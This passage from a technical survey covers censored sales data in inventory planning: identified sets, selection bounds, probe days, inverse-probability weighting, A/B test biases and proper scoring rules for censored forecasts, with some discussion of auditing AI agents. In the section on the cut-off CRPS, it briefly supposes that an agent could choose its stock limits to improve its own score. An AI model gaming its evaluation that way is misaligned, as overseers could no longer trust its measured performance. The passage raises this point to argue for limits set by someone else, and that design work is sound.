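Huang and colleagues tested their system on the last 30 days of each record. For 20 of the 30 products, it produced a rule that cost less than the best of five standard rules, with an average saving of 9.2% in those cases. The reconstructed demand could have favored the new rules. On flagged days, it comes from a formula based on displays, discounts, advertising and the day of the week, which the new rules could also use but the standard ones didn't. How much this matters depends on the number of flagged days. Days without any sales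 made up only 4.0% of the test periods on average, but the procedure also flags days with low sales.

Huang and colleagues say that their procedure doesn't recover true demand perfectly. They keep the original sales, the flags and the size of each adjustment with the data, so anyone can reconstruct demand differently, recalculate the costs and check whether the new rules still do better.

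## What can censored records never show, and how much experimentation is needed?

If a shop has never stocked more than 120 units, its records can't show how often demand reaches 121. The product whose demand is 50, 100 or 150 units with equal chance would sell out at 120 on a third of days. Judging only from the records, demand on those days could be 120 every time, or 150, or 1,000, and average demand would then be 90, 100 or 383. Another ten years of records at the same limit would make the observed frequencies more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities. The identified set is all the demand distributions that fit the records and the stated assumptions equally well.

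### What the unseen range costs

A wide identified set doesn't always matter for choosing the order. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) shows when it does, using the highest stock level on record, λ, and the share of days, G, on which demand is below λ. If G is at least the newsvendor ratio, the best order lies in the visible range and can be found from a long enough record. When λ is 120, G is two-thirds, which is enough for the earlier example's ratio of 0.6 but not for 0.75.

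The most that a shop with the higher ratio can do is choose the order whose worst possible loss is smallest. For this it needs M, the highest order it could conceivably want, because without such a ceiling the possible loss is unlimited. If r is the newsvendor ratio and h the cost of an unsold unit, the safest order is

λ + (M − λ)(r − G)/(1 − G),

and it can cost up to h(M − λ)(r − G)/(1 − G) a day more than the best order. No method can guarantee a smaller loss, even with infinitely many records.

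Suppose an unsold unit costs $1, a missed sale costs $3 and M is 200. The formula gives an order of 140 and a possible loss of $20 a day. The table compares this order with two simpler choices.

| Order | Extra daily cost if hidden demand is always 120 | Extra daily cost if it is always 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | $0 | $26.67 |
| 140 | $20 | $20 |
| 200 | $80 | $0 |

The hidden demand is 150, so ordering 140 costs only $3.33 a day more than the best order. But the shop can't tell this from its records.

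Raising the highest stock level from 120 to 140 would cut the possible loss to $15, and any level above 150 would eventually remove it. Hssaine and Sinclair also propose an ordering rule for shops that don't know which situation they are in. The rule estimates G from the days at the highest stock level. If the estimate is clearly above the newsvendor ratio, the rule orders the matching quantile of those days' sales. If it is clearly below, the rule uses the formula, and if the comparison is unclear, it orders λ. The rule's avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days at the highest level, so halving it takes four times as many such days.

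### When busy days get more stock

These results assume that past limits were unrelated to demand. When an agent sets the limits from its own forecasts, even the frequencies inside the visible range become uncertain. This happens, for example, if the shop stocks 60 units when it expects a quiet day and 120 when it expects a busy one, but doesn't record what it expected.

| Expected day | Stock | Days with demand of 50 | Days with demand of 100 | Days with demand of 150 |
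|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Busy | 120 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each demand level still occurs on eight of the 24 days. But only the busy days show whether demand that reached 100 went higher, and on those days it did so 60% of the time. The Kaplan–Meier estimator applies this fraction to the quiet days as well, so it estimates a 40% chance of demand above 100 when the true chance is 33%. A shop with a newsvendor ratio of 0.65 should order 100, but with this estimate it would order more than 120. A longer record would not correct the error if the shop kept the same stocking habits.

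Recording the forecasts would reveal the problem but not solve it. On days the shop expected to be quiet, it never stocked more than 60, so it has no evidence of how often demand on those days was 100 rather than 150.

Chen, Jin and Qin measure how far the hidden days may differ from the visible ones with a single number, Γ, which they call the selection bound. For each demand level, they take the days when demand reached at least that level and divide them into days when stock was high enough to show whether demand stopped there and days when it wasn't. Γ is the largest factor by which the odds that demand stopped at that level may differ between the two groups, in either direction.

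In the example, when demand reached 100 on busy days, it stopped there on four days and went higher on six, so the odds of stopping were 2 to 3. On the quiet days the odds were 2 to 1, three times as high. If an analyst assumes a bound of 3 on this ratio, the chance of demand above 100 lies between 33% and 45%, which just includes the truth. A bound of 2 gives a range of 36% to 44%, which excludes it. A bound of 1 means that hidden and visible days are alike, and it gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

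The selection bound, Γ, is separate from how often a shop sells out. A shop that sells out on most days can still have a Γ of 1 if its limits are unrelated to demand.

### Opposite orders from the same record

Chen, Jin and Qin open their paper with the example of an item that at most one customer wants in each period. In the long-run log, 20% of periods show demand of zero and 20% show demand of one. In the other 60%, the shop had no stock, so demand is unknown. Both possible values appear in the log, so no demand lies above the visible range, and the only unknown is how often each value occurs.

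Zeros and ones are equally common in the visible periods, so the odds of zero demand there are 1:1. With a selection bound of 11, the odds in the hidden periods can be anywhere between 1:11 and 11:1. So between one-twelfth and eleven-twelfths of the hidden periods had zero demand, or 5% to 55% of all periods. Adding the 20% of all periods that visibly had zero demand puts the overall chance of zero demand between 25% and 75%.

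Placing an order costs 0.30, an unsold item costs 0.20 and a missed sale costs 0.80. If p is the chance of zero demand, ordering one item costs 0.30 + 0.20p on average, and ordering nothing costs 0.80(1 − p). At p = 25%, ordering costs 0.35 and not ordering costs 0.60, so the shop should order. At p = 75%, the costs are 0.45 and 0.20, so it shouldn't. Whichever rule the shop picks, it could pay 0.25 too much in every period.

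| Selection bound | Possible chance of zero demand | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 35% to 65% | 0.15 |
| 11 | 25% to 75% | 0.25 |
| None | 20% to 80% | 0.30 |

Chen, Jin and Qin call this remaining loss data debt. It is the smallest worst-case extra cost that one fixed ordering rule can achieve when the frequencies in the log are known exactly. A shop can do better by choosing at random. Tossing a coin each period would halve the worst expected loss to 0.125.

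Data debt can be zero even when demand is uncertain, because every distribution in the identified set may have the same best order. If a missed sale in this example cost 2 instead of 0.80, the shop should order at every value of p between 25% and 75%.

Stock that carries over can create debt even when each period alone has none. In another of the paper's examples, the chance that a customer wants the item is between 35% and 65% in each of two periods. An item costs 0.70 to buy and a missed sale costs 1. In a single period, buying is never worthwhile, because it saves at most 0.65 on average. But an item bought at the start and kept for both periods sells if anyone wants it in either one, which has a chance of between 58% and 88%. Buying now is worthwhile only if the true chance is above 70%, and the debt is 0.1225.

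### Who has to justify the bound

The analyst can't get the selection bound from the log, because the bound depends on days when the log doesn't show full demand. The analyst has to justify a value using knowledge of how the shop set its stock, outside data, or periods when somebody deliberately stocked enough to see all demand. If an automated agent placed the orders, knowing how the stock was set means finding out which signals drove those orders and how well the signals predicted demand.

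Guessing too low a bound is dangerous, and more data make the problem worse. In one of Chen, Jin and Qin's simulations, the true bound was 3 but the analyst assumed 1.5. With 100 records, the estimated set of distributions contained the true one 98.5% of the time, mainly because small samples have wide margins of error. With 1,000 records, it did so only 25.4% of the time, because the margins had narrowed around the wrong answer.

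A higher bound Γ is safer, but it reduces precision and requires more data. The number of records needed to get within a given distance of the data debt is proportional to Γ, so a bound of 10 requires about twice as many as a bound of 5. The extra records do not reduce the debt itself.

### A few days of extra stock

Deliberately stocking more on some days reduces both kinds of uncertainty, and few such days may be needed. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate how much a shop gains when it replaces a few of its censored records with fully observed ones. They measure this by worst-case regret, the expected extra cost of an ordering method under the demand distribution least favourable to it. In their main comparison, the newsvendor ratio is 0.8, and the shop normally stocks 80% of the highest possible demand but stocks the full maximum on a few days.

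The table converts their results to a product with demand of at most 200 units, where each unsold unit costs $1 and each missed sale costs $4. All rows use 50 records. The last column is for an ordering method they designed by computer to minimise worst-case regret.

| Fully observed days | Kaplan–Meier | Optimised method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $43 | $32 |
| 1 | $33 | $18 |
| 2 | $26 | $11 |
| 5 | $17 | $10 |

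One fully observed day cuts Kaplan–Meier's worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and five cut it by about 61%. With five such days, the optimised method comes within 5.3% of the best any method could guarantee if all 50 days were fully observed.

One day matters so much partly because Kaplan–Meier in effect redistributes each sellout's weight among the records with higher sales, or places it at the maximum possible demand if there are none. When all the sellouts are at 160 units, a single probe day with demand of 170 receives all their weight. The improvement is therefore fragile, because the estimate of the whole hidden range depends on that one day. A probe on a day when demand stays below 160 reveals nothing about the hidden range.

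Each probe in this example adds 40 units to the usual stock and costs at most $40, if none of the extra units sell. Five probes cost at most $200 and reduce the worst-case loss by $26 in every later period. This comparison overstates the benefit of the probes, because the $26 is a reduction in the upper limit on loss under the worst distribution, and the actual saving could be much smaller.

Without any probes, Kaplan–Meier's worst-case regret stops falling after a few tens of records. When a shop usually stocks 70% of the maximum, 95 ordinary days and five fully observed ones give about the same guarantee as 100 days at 90% of the maximum. The shop can place five large orders instead of holding almost 30% more stock every day.

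The benefit disappears if the shop treats sales as demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki find that, for a method that does this, adding censored records to a few uncensored ones can raise the worst-case regret, because the censored records outnumber the uncensored ones. As the record grows, the regret settles at the same level no matter how many probe days the shop started with.

All these figures assume that demand on probe days follows the same distribution as on other days. A shop that places its large orders only before holidays would violate this assumption, as in the earlier example of the quiet and busy days.

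### Stocking extra in order to learn

As early as 1999, Martin Lariviere and Evan Porteus showed that a manager who sees only sales, and updates beliefs about demand after each period, should stock more than the amount that maximises the current period's expected profit. The extra units can reveal demand that would otherwise stay hidden. The benefit is larger when more periods remain in which to use the information.

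Besbes and Muharremoglu later compared how much a manager loses over many periods under different kinds of records. When demand comes in whole units, the total extra cost can stay below a fixed ceiling if the manager sees either demand itself or sales plus the lost-sales indicator. If the manager sees only sales, the total extra cost grows with the logarithm of the number of periods, because the manager has to keep experimenting. Knowing whether any customer left empty-handed can therefore replace much of the experimentation, even without knowing how many did.

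Some learning methods raise stock in this way without a separate rule for experiments. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) study one in *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor*. Each period, the agent draws one plausible demand distribution at random, with probability proportional to how well it fits the evidence, and orders the amount that would be best if that distribution were correct. They assume demand follows a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, and that the agent knows the curve's shape but not its scale.

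In the simplest Weibull case, the exponential distribution, the estimate of average demand is roughly total sales divided by the number of days without a sellout. If a shop sells 400 units in ten days and never runs out, the estimate is 40 a day. If it sells the same amount but runs out on five of the days, the estimate is 80. Low orders cause sellouts, which push later orders up, so this agent avoids the spiral-down described earlier. Chen, Qin and colleagues prove that its total extra cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so the average extra cost per period approaches zero. The guarantee depends on the assumed shape, which the agent uses to infer how much demand exceeded its stock when it sold out.

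### Randomised limits and inverse-probability weighting

An agent that raises its own orders to learn will produce better records, but an outsider may still be unable to tell why stock was high on a given day. Randomisation solves this problem. The agent first records the limit it intends to use, and then a random draw determines whether to replace it with a much higher one. Chen, Jin and Qin recommend this sequence for an audit because the draw then can't depend on anything the agent knows about the day. The log must also include the probability of each possible limit.

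With those probabilities, an analyst can correct for the days that are missing. Inverse-probability weighting counts each visible day in proportion to one over its chance of being visible. The estimate of average demand over n days is

(1/n) × the sum of D/p over all days without a sellout,

where D is the demand on that day and p is the probability that the limit would be higher than D.

Suppose the shop has 60 days that it expects to be quiet. It normally stocks 60 on such days but raises the limit to 200 with probability one in five. As before, demand on quiet days is 50 half the time, 100 a third of the time and 150 a sixth of the time. If the draws match these probabilities exactly, the visible days are as follows:

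| Demand | Visible days | Chance of being visible | Weight per day | Days represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 100 | 4 | 1/5 | 5 | 20 |
| 150 | 2 | 1/5 | 5 | 10 |

The weighted average is 83.3 units, which is exactly right. The plain average of the 36 visible days is only 61.1. The weighted average leaves out the 24 sellouts but accounts for them by giving extra weight to the six probe days with high demand.

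The method fails when some outcome has no chance of being visible. If the shop never raised its limit above 60 units, demand of 100 and 150 would never appear, and no weight can correct for days missing from the data. The formula would then give an average of 25 units. Adding up the weights can reveal this failure, because they should total about 60, the number of days, and here they would total only 30.

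Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. If the shop raised its limit one day in a hundred, a single busy probe day would count as a hundred days, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether one occurred. To estimate the share of quiet days when demand is at least 100, with a standard error of five percentage points, the shop needs about 900 days if it probes on one day in five and 3,900 if it probes on one day in twenty. These periods include 180 and 195 probe days, so a lower probability mainly spreads a similar number of probes over a longer time.

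The correction also assumes that the extra stock doesn't change demand. This might be false in a bakery where a full shelf attracts customers, but the shop could avoid the problem by keeping the extra loaves out of sight.

Probes can also increase certainty without saving any money. Chen, Jin and Qin simulated a two-period problem in which an analyst had 1,000 ordinary records and added observations from the hidden group. With 1,600 added observations, the analyst could prove in all 500 runs of both scenarios that the current ordering rule was the best one, although the exact demand distribution was still unknown. But the rule had been the best from the start, so the observations didn't lower its operating cost. With only 25 or 50 added observations, the update replaced a good rule with a worse one 18 times.

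The proof worked when the analyst used the new data to estimate the hidden group's demand directly. When the analyst instead reduced the same 1,600 observations to a single value of Γ, the worst-case loss stayed at an average of 0.38 in one scenario and 0.40 in the other.

### Choosing where to probe

A shop can raise its limit on any day, but some systems reach the situations that matter only after a series of earlier decisions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, October 2026) addresses this harder case. Its goal is to estimate how well a new agent would perform, using logs from an older system and a limited number of trial runs.

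A new agent's score can be estimated from another agent's logs by giving each recorded result a weight of d/q, where d is how often the new agent would take that action in that situation and q is how often the combination appears in the logs. When q is zero and d isn't, the logs alone can't determine the new agent's score.

The method chooses trial runs to fill the most important gaps in the logs. It first uses the logs to estimate how each action leads from one situation to the next, and how often the new agent would meet each combination of situation and action. It then searches for a way of acting in the trials that minimises the sum of d²/q over all combinations, where d is how often the new agent would meet a combination and q is how often it appears in the logs and planned trials together. The sum becomes very large if the new agent often meets a combination that the data rarely contain.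 The search considers only sequences of situations that the system could go through. After each batch of trials, the method updates its estimates and plans the next batch, usually in three rounds.

Li and colleagues first tested it on a small grid where an agent has to walk around a wall to reach a goal. The new agent's true score was 3.016, and the old logs rarely covered its route. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square) with 100 logged runs. With the logs alone, the error was 2.97, almost as large as the score.

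| Trial runs | Random actions | Running the new agent | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Five designed probes were more accurate than 200 runs with random actions. Simply running the new agent was less accurate than the probes at first, but after 20 runs the difference was small.

Designed probes kept their advantage longer in a simulated moon landing. With 2,000 logged runs and 200 trials, the typical error was 2.5 for designed probes, 7.6 for running the new agent and 11.3 for running the old agent with some random actions, against a true score of about 14. In a driving simulator that replayed real traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, 50 designed probes cut the error by 70% compared with 1,000 logged runs alone, while running the new agent 50 times cut it by 39%. With 200 trials the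 two methods were almost equal, and with 500 logged runs and 100 trials, running the new agent was slightly better.

The designed probes are therefore most useful when trials are scarce. Li and colleagues count every trial equally, but in a shop a trial with 200 units can cost far more than one with 130. They also treat each action separately, but a day with 120 units in stock shows exactly what the shop would have sold with any smaller amount. A probe method built for inventory could use this to reduce the number of trials needed.

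### A/B tests of stocking rules

A company that only wants to know which of two stocking rules earns more can compare them without estimating the hidden demand. If a missed sale costs only the lost margin, profit equals the margin on all demand minus the newsvendor cost. The company doesn't know the margin on all demand, but it is the same under both rules, so it cancels when the profits are compared. The company can therefore use recorded profits to tell which rule has the lower newsvendor cost.

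The difficulty is that the two rules can affect each other during the test. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, study this for a warehouse with limited space, where the old and new rules use different demand forecasts. They analyse three designs:

- In a switchback test, all products switch at random between the old and new rules from one period to the next.
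- In an item-level test, each product gets one rule and keeps it throughout.
- In a pairwise test, the assignment depends on both the product and the period.

Leftover stock distorts the switchback test. Suppose the new rule stocks 100 units and the old one 60. On a day under the new rule, demand is only 20, so 80 units remain. The next day, the test switches to the old rule, which would stock 60 but already has 80. If demand that day is 100, it sells all 80. The old rule gets credit for 20 sales that it would have missed on its own, so the new rule looks less valuable than it is.

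Shared space distorts the item-level test in the other direction. Suppose two products each have daily demand of 100, and the warehouse holds 160 units. The old rule would stock 60 of each and sell 120 units. The new rule would stock 100 of each, but only 80 of each fit, so it would sell 160. The true gain is 20 units per product. In a test with one product under each rule, both orders fit, so the new rule sells 100 units and the old one sells 60. The measured gain is therefore 40 units per product, twice the true figure.

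Chen, Bai and colleagues prove that the direction of the error depends on how the two forecasts differ.

| Difference between the forecasts | Switchback test | Item-level test | Pairwise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the average | Tends to understate the gain | Tends to overstate it | Less biased than item-level |
| Mostly in the spread | Typically overstates the gain | Almost unbiased in large tests | More biased than item-level |

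A forecaster that has corrected a spiral-down will differ from the old one mainly in its average forecast. To compare them, a company could run both a switchback and an item-level test, and the true gain would probably lie between the two results. If the new forecaster mainly estimates uncertainty better, the item-level test is better.

These results assume that unmet demand disappears. Chen, Bai and colleagues cite separate work showing that when customers switch to another product after a stockout, standard tests overstate the gain. They checked their own conclusions on the Dingdong grocery data, but had to estimate the censored demand and simulate how customers respond to stockouts. The check supports the predicted directions, though it relies on the kind of demand estimate that a live test is meant to avoid.

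## Which scores stay valid when outcomes are censored?

Most sales records come from ordinary trading, without probes or randomised limits, but the sellout flag still shows each day whether demand reached the limit. If a forecaster states the chance of a sellout in advance, a scorer can check that probability against the flag without estimating hidden demand.

### Scoring the chance of a sellout

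The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, counting a sellout as 1 and any other day as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose daily demand is again 50, 100 or 150 with equal chance, and the shop stocks 51 units. A forecaster who says demand is always 50 gives a sellout no chance. Two days in three sell out, so the average score is 0.667. A forecaster who states the true probability of 2/3 scores

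2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.222.

No other fixed probability gets a lower average score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting its true probabilities.

A scorer can also check calibration by comparing stated probabilities with how often sellouts occur. This works even for an agent that publishes only its orders. An agent that follows the newsvendor rule with a ratio of 0.75 expects to sell out on about 25% of days. If it sells out on 40 days out of 100, it has almost certainly forecast demand too low, because chance would rarely move the count more than about nine days from 25.

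Good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster is skilful. In the earlier example of quiet and busy days, demand reaches 100 on half of the quiet days and five-sixths of the busy ones. With 51 units in stock every day, a forecaster that always forecasts a probability of 2/3 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that forecasts 1/2 on quiet days and 5/6 on busy ones. The second has the better Brier score, 0.194 compared with 0.222.

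However, the flag tests the forecast at only one level. A forecaster who gives demand a 1/3 chance of being 50 and a 2/3 chance of being 51 also gives a sellout a 2/3 chance. That forecast scores 0.222 too, although its average is 50.7 units and true demand averages 100.

### Cutting off the forecast as well as the outcome

Sales figures contain more information than the flag, and a scorer can use it by censoring the forecast at the same limit as the record. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of scores this way, applying an ordinary proper score to the censored forecast. With a limit of 120, a forecast that demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 becomes a forecast of sales of 50, sales of 100 or a sellout, each with a one-third chance.

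Applied to the logarithmic score, this gives the censored log score:

- −log f(D) on a day with stock left over, where f(D) is the probability the forecast gave to that day's demand (or its probability density, if demand is continuous);
- −log P(D ≥ C) on a sellout, where P(D ≥ C) is the chance the forecast gave to demand of at least the limit.

This score is the negative of the Tobit likelihood from the section on estimation, computed separately for each day. Mukherjee and colleagues use the same quantity to train a demand model, but here it scores a finished forecast.

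With a limit of 120, the true distribution scores 1.10 on average, using natural logarithms. A forecast that gives 50 units an 80% chance and the other two levels 10% each scores 1.61. The forecast that demand is always 50 gets an infinitely bad score the first time 100 people come, because it gave that outcome zero probability. Some scorers want a penalty that harsh, but it means a single day can decide a whole comparison.

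Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) developed this kind of score in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* to compare forecasts over one region of interest, such as large financial losses. They warn that earlier scores, which weighted the likelihood, favoured forecasts that put more probability in that region. The same bias arises if a shop averages −log f(D) over its days and counts sellouts as zero. At a limit of 120, the true distribution scores 0.73, while a forecast that splits all its probability between 50 and 100 gets a better (lower) score of 0.46.

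One repair is to divide f(D) by the forecast's total probability below the limit. Both forecasts then get the same score, because both assign equal probability to 50 and 100 on days without a sellout. The true distribution no longer loses, but the score doesn't measure how well a forecast predicts the frequency of sellouts. Adding a log score for whether a sellout occurred fixes this, and the sum is exactly the censored log score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes a general version of this result by Holzmann and Klar, in which a score confined to one region becomes sensitive to everything in that region once the scorer adds a proper score for whether the outcome fell outside it.

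The censored log score is proper. This is because, for any given limit, the true demand distribution implies a true distribution of records, and a forecaster who states that distribution gets the best ordinary log score on average. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof by Diks and colleagues to limits that vary at random.

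The formula for censored cases must match how the flag treats ties between demand D and the limit C. Many papers use P(D > C) because their flag excludes ties. The sellout flag includes them, so the right term is P(D ≥ C), as in the airline model of *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026). Using the wrong term can reverse a ranking. For example, when stock is 50 units and every day is a sellout, P(D > C) gives the true distribution a score of 0.41 but gives a perfect score of zero to a forecast that demand is always 100.

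### The cut-off CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome in units of demand. Write F(x) for the forecast chance that demand is at most x, and 1{D ≤ x} for a quantity that equals 1 if demand was at most x and 0 otherwise. The cut-off version is

the integral from 0 to C of (F(x) − 1{D ≤ x})² dx.

This score adds up Brier scores for the question "will demand be at most x?" at every level x below the limit C. The record is enough to answer the question at each of these levels. Demand is known on an ordinary day, and on a sellout it was at least C, so the answer is always no.

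| Limit | Forecast of always 50 | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| 120 | 40 | 15.6 |
| 150 | 50 | 22.2 |

At a limit of 120, the forecast that demand is always 50 scores 0 on slow days, 50 on days with demand of 100 and 70 on sellouts, for an average of 40. At a limit of 50, both forecasts score 0. The score is still valid at that limit, because a forecaster gains nothing by lying, but it doesn't distinguish between the two forecasts.

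The table also shows why a scorer shouldn't compare averages from different limits. The forecast of always 50 gets 0 under a limit of 50, while the true distribution gets 15.6 under a limit of 120. Forecasters need to face the same limits, preferably set by someone else, since an agent could otherwise choose limits that improve its own score. If limits vary, the scorer can impose a common cap by keeping only the periods whose limit reached the cap and counting their sales only up to it. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* uses this method for learning. In the earlier record with twelve days at 60 units and twelve at 120, a cap of 60 keeps all 24 days, and a cap of 120 keeps only the twelve at 120.

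Weather forecasters use the same score at the opposite end of the scale. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) explains that it moves all the probability below a threshold onto the threshold itself, so that only the forecast above it matters. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) applies it to radar forecasts of rain, each made up of 20 simulated outcomes, by raising every value below the rain threshold to the threshold. A shop would instead lower every simulated demand above the limit to the limit. If the simulated demands are x₁ to x_N and zᵢ is the smaller of xᵢ and C, the score for a day with sales Y is

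(1/N) × Σ|zᵢ − Y| − (1/2N²) × ΣΣ|zᵢ − zⱼ|.

For simulated demands of 50, 100 and 150 and a sellout at 120, the first part is 30, the second is 15.6, and the score is the difference, 14.4.

If the forecast is a single number f, the formula reduces to the absolute difference between sales and the smaller of f and C. This removes one fault of scoring against sales. When a limit of 90 caps recorded sales, a forecaster who says 100 no longer loses points for the ten units above the limit.

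Agents that follow the newsvendor rule may state only a quantile of demand. Jonkers and colleagues apply the same cutoff to the usual quantile score. For a 75% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit the forecast falls short and 0.25 for each unit it overshoots. With a limit of 120, a forecast of 100 scores 9.2, while the correct forecast of 150 and a far too high forecast of 200 both score 7.5, because the scorer lowers both to 120.

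### The condition on the limit

These scores are valid for comparing forecasts over many days only if the limit is unrelated to demand once we account for the forecaster's information. Jonkers and colleagues point out that this holds automatically when that information determines the limit. An agent that sets its stock purely from the information behind its forecast therefore meets the condition for its own forecasts. The condition would fail if a manager heard about a festival and raised the order after the agent had made its forecast.

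The censored log score can reward a wrong forecast when a rival forecaster knows less than whoever set the limit. Suppose again that the shop stocks 60 units when it expects a quiet day and 120 when it expects a busy one. A rival who can't tell which days are which should give each demand level a one-third chance. That honest forecast averages 0.925, but the rival would do slightly better, at 0.917, by giving 150 units a 40% chance. The Kaplan–Meier estimator produced the same wrong 40% from these records.

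A scorer can avoid this by telling every forecaster the limit before they forecast, so that the limit contains no information about demand that a forecaster lacks. Each forecaster then predicts demand on a day when the shop stocked that amount, and the scores are fair up to that amount.

### Weighted scores from survival analysis

Much of the work on scoring censored outcomes comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death or the return of a disease. A patient who leaves a study early is like a sold-out day, because the researchers know only that the event came later. Graf and colleagues (1999) proposed a widely used weighted Brier score for such data in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*. It uses inverse-probability weighting, and random censoring doesn't distort it when there is enough data.

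For example, in the 24-day record, the shop set its limits by the calendar, and the question was whether demand would exceed 100.

| Days | Answer | Chance of seeing the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days with sales of 50 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 days with sales of 100 | no | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 sellouts at 120 | yes | 1/2 | 2 |
| 8 sellouts at 60 | unknown | – | 0 |

The weighted days add up to 16 for "no" and 8 for "yes", so the forecast that scores best is one-third, the true chance. Without the weights, the best-scoring forecast on the 16 days with known answers would be one-quarter.

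Hospitals need weights because they usually don't know when a patient who died would have left the study. A shop that logs its daily stock doesn't need them, because it can score just the days when stock was above 100, which also gives one-third. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) proposes an unweighted score for studies where every participant's potential censoring time is known.

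They also show that the weighted score stops being valid when the forecaster's information reveals the limit. In the example of quiet and busy days, scorers who ignored the type of day would still give known answers at 100 or above a weight of 2. On quiet days, the only known answers are "no". A forecaster who puts the chance of demand above 100 at 0% on quiet days and 55% on busy ones would then get a better (lower) score, 0.227, than one who states the true 17% and 50%, who would get 0.236. Weighting by the correct chances for each type of day doesn't help, because on quiet days the chance of seeing demand of 100 is zero.

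Rindt and colleagues constructed examples in which three widely used scores prefer a false distribution to the true one.

| Score | Better if | True distribution | False distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent concordance | higher | 0.541 | 0.749 |
| Brier, Kaplan–Meier weights | lower | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Survival-CRPS | lower | 3.884 | 1.646 |

The censored log score ranked the true distribution first in all three examples. Concordance measures how often a model orders pairs of cases correctly, so it is a poor measure of whether the probabilities are right. The Brier score fails in its example because the censoring depends on the patient's characteristics, but the weights don't take them into account.

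The survival-CRPS, which was proposed as a proper score, matches the cut-off CRPS except that it also counts errors beyond the limit on days without a sellout. With a limit of 120, the true distribution scores 17.8. A forecast that replaces 150 with 120 gets a better score, 15.6, because it puts no probability above the limit and so avoids the extra penalty on those days. The cut-off CRPS gives both forecasts 15.6.

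Scores can also fail when their weights come from the forecast being scored. Jonkers and colleagues compared a true distribution with four false ones under each of four censoring patterns. Their own scores, which use the same weights for every forecast, always ranked the true distribution first. A log score with weights recomputed from each forecast ranked it second under three patterns, and a Brier score of this type ranked it last under one. Agents that fill in their own hidden demand have the same problem, as described earlier. Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, offer another proper score that adjusts for censoring, which they designed for training models on large datasets.

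These findings have had limited influence on practice. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025. About 72% used metrics that didn't fit the paper's stated aim, or failed to justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring.

### When nothing justifies the condition

If hidden factors affect both the limit and the outcome, more data doesn't correct the weighted score. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) simulated this with 30% of outcomes censored, using the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over a period. Under the most damaging pattern, the 95% interval around the weighted score contained the correct value in 64% of simulations with 250 cases but only 12% with 1,000, because the interval narrowed while the estimate's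 error stayed about the same.

One response is to assume a particular relationship between the limit and the outcome. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) does this with a copula, a formula for how two quantities vary together. Its score uses the copula to fill in each hidden event time and gives less weight to cases censored early. Across 12 datasets with simulated outcomes, this score was on average 12–16% closer to the correct value than the weighted score. But you can't tell from the records whether the chosen copula is right.

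The alternative is to report the best and worst scores that the hidden outcomes allow. The bakery in the first section sold out on three days, when demand was at least 50, 50 and 65 loaves. If demand could not have exceeded 120 loaves on any day, the forecasts' mean absolute error was between 6 and 45 loaves, and on average they were between zero and 39 loaves too low. The true mean absolute error was 18 loaves, and the forecasts were actually 12 loaves too low on average. The range for the bias is wide, but it excludes the +20% bias found by scoring only the in-stock days.

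When a forecaster gives a probability p that demand will exceed some level and the outcome is hidden, that day adds either p² or (1 − p)² to the Brier total, a difference of |1 − 2p|. A 90% forecast could score 0.01 or 0.81, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A narrow range of possible totals can therefore mean that the forecaster gave probabilities close to 50%.

For forecasts that give a whole distribution, the scorer can calculate the full CRPS under the most and least favourable values of hidden demand. The next table uses a limit of 120 and assumes that demand never exceeds 200. Without a maximum demand, the worst-case CRPS would have no upper bound.

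| Forecast | Cut-off CRPS | Best case | Worst case | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 40 | 40 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Always 100 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 50, 100 or 150 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| 50, 100 or 200 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 33.3 | 27.8 |

When the scorer calculates the difference for each possible demand, the true distribution is better than "always 100" by between 4.4 and 11.1 units. The two can be ranked even though their ranges overlap, because both forecasters face the same hidden demand, so one can't get its best case while the other gets its worst. The last two forecasts can't be ranked, because the difference runs from 5.6 units in favour of one to 5.6 in favour of the other.

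Komiyama and Matsuda worked out these ranges for the integrated Brier score and applied them to three prediction models on each of three real datasets.

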